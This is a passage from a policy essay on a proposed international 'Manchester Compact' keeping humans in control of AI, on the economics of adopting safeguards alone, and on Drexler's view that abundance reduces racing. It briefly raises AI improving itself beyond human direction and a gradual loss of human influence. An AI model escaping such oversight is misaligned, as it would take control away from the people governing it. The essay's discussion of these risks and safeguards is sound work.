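The British government wants countries to agree on some limits. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on them to accept the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

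The compact would have four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

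According to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham was responding mainly to the prospect of AI improving itself without human direction, which he said had come much closer in recent months. The guardrails fit that danger well. Incident reports and outside checks would also have helped people learn about failures like the July attack.

The guardrails address the automated economy less directly. Every system in Alexander's battery company could obey its owner, report its faults and pass an independent inspection while the company gradually stopped serving people. Burnham said elected governments should shape AI's future, but the guardrails don't cover who owns automated companies or how people would keep their influence without wages.

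The compact is also only a proposal, and the announcement mentions no penalties for countries that ignore it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. That order makes sense if Britain fears losing business to less regulated countries, but British safeguards may have to wait for other governments.

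### The cost of acting alone

A country that slows its growth by adopting a safeguard alone falls further behind its rivals when economies are growing faster. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one adopts a safeguard that cuts its growth rate by a fifth. If it grows by 4 per cent a year and its rival by 5, its economy will be about 17 per cent smaller than its rival's after 20 years. If AI raises those rates to 40 and 50 per cent, it will be about 75 per cent smaller. If both countries adopt the safeguard, both grow more slowly, but neither falls behind.

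Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have the least influence. Drexler's architecture has a similar difficulty. In 2023 he wrote that preventing dangerous agents might require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

Some safeguards cost little or even pay for themselves. Anthropic's office shop did better once its AI manager had to check prices before answering customers, and businesses may prefer to trade with agents whose identity they can verify. A country with many rich consumers can apply its rules to any foreign company that wants to sell there. This gives governments a good reason to act while their citizens still have most of the spending power.

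### Would abundance weaken the motive to race?

Drexler responds to the problem of competition by arguing that AI could make everyone so much richer that fighting over shares would no longer be worthwhile. If total resources could grow a thousandfold, a country that received half of them would be 500 times richer than if it owned everything today, so it would be foolish to risk that half to get 90 per cent.

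The argument assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth about as much as the last, so extra resources matter less to those who already have a lot. Suppose two countries each have half the world's resources. They can share future growth equally, or one can start a race in which the winner gets 90 per cent of everything and the loser keeps a tenth of what it has now. The table shows how likely a country must be to win for racing to be worthwhile.

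| How the country values wealth | Without growth | With thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth the same | 80% | 94% |
| Each extra dollar is worth the same | 53% | 56% |

Abundance therefore makes a cautious country considerably less willing to race, but it has little effect on one that just wants as much as possible. The result also depends on what the loser gets. If the loser receives 10 per cent of whatever exists after the race, a country with logarithmic utility needs a 73 per cent chance of winning to justify racing, with or without growth. Abundance discourages racing only if the loser could miss out on it. Drexler thinks this could happen, and adds that no country can be confident of winning.

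Drexler concedes that abundance "doesn't address security". A country that becomes 500 times richer may still fear a neighbour that becomes 900 times richer and could use its wealth to build weapons. He proposes defensive systems that others can verify, and ways to reveal particular facts without giving away other secrets. For example, inspection software might confirm that a factory was not making attack drones, but keep secret what it did make. These measures could reduce the fear of attack, but countries would have to trust them before they stopped racing.

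Drexler also says that his argument applies to a single large decision, not to a series of small steps, and competition between companies usually consists of small steps. A company that stops reviewing its AI's decisions may gain a few customers this year without risking anyone's share of a future abundance. A company that keeps reviewing them may go bankrupt before that abundance arrives. In *AI Prospects*, the introduction to his series of essays, Drexler accepts that competition narrows the choices available in the near term.

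He therefore suggests that analysts work out methods of verification and plans for cooperation now, even while their governments compete, so that leaders have something to adopt if a crisis changes their minds. This is practical because it needs very little agreement in advance. It would help most in a sudden crisis, but during a gradual loss of influence, leaders might never feel they had to change course.
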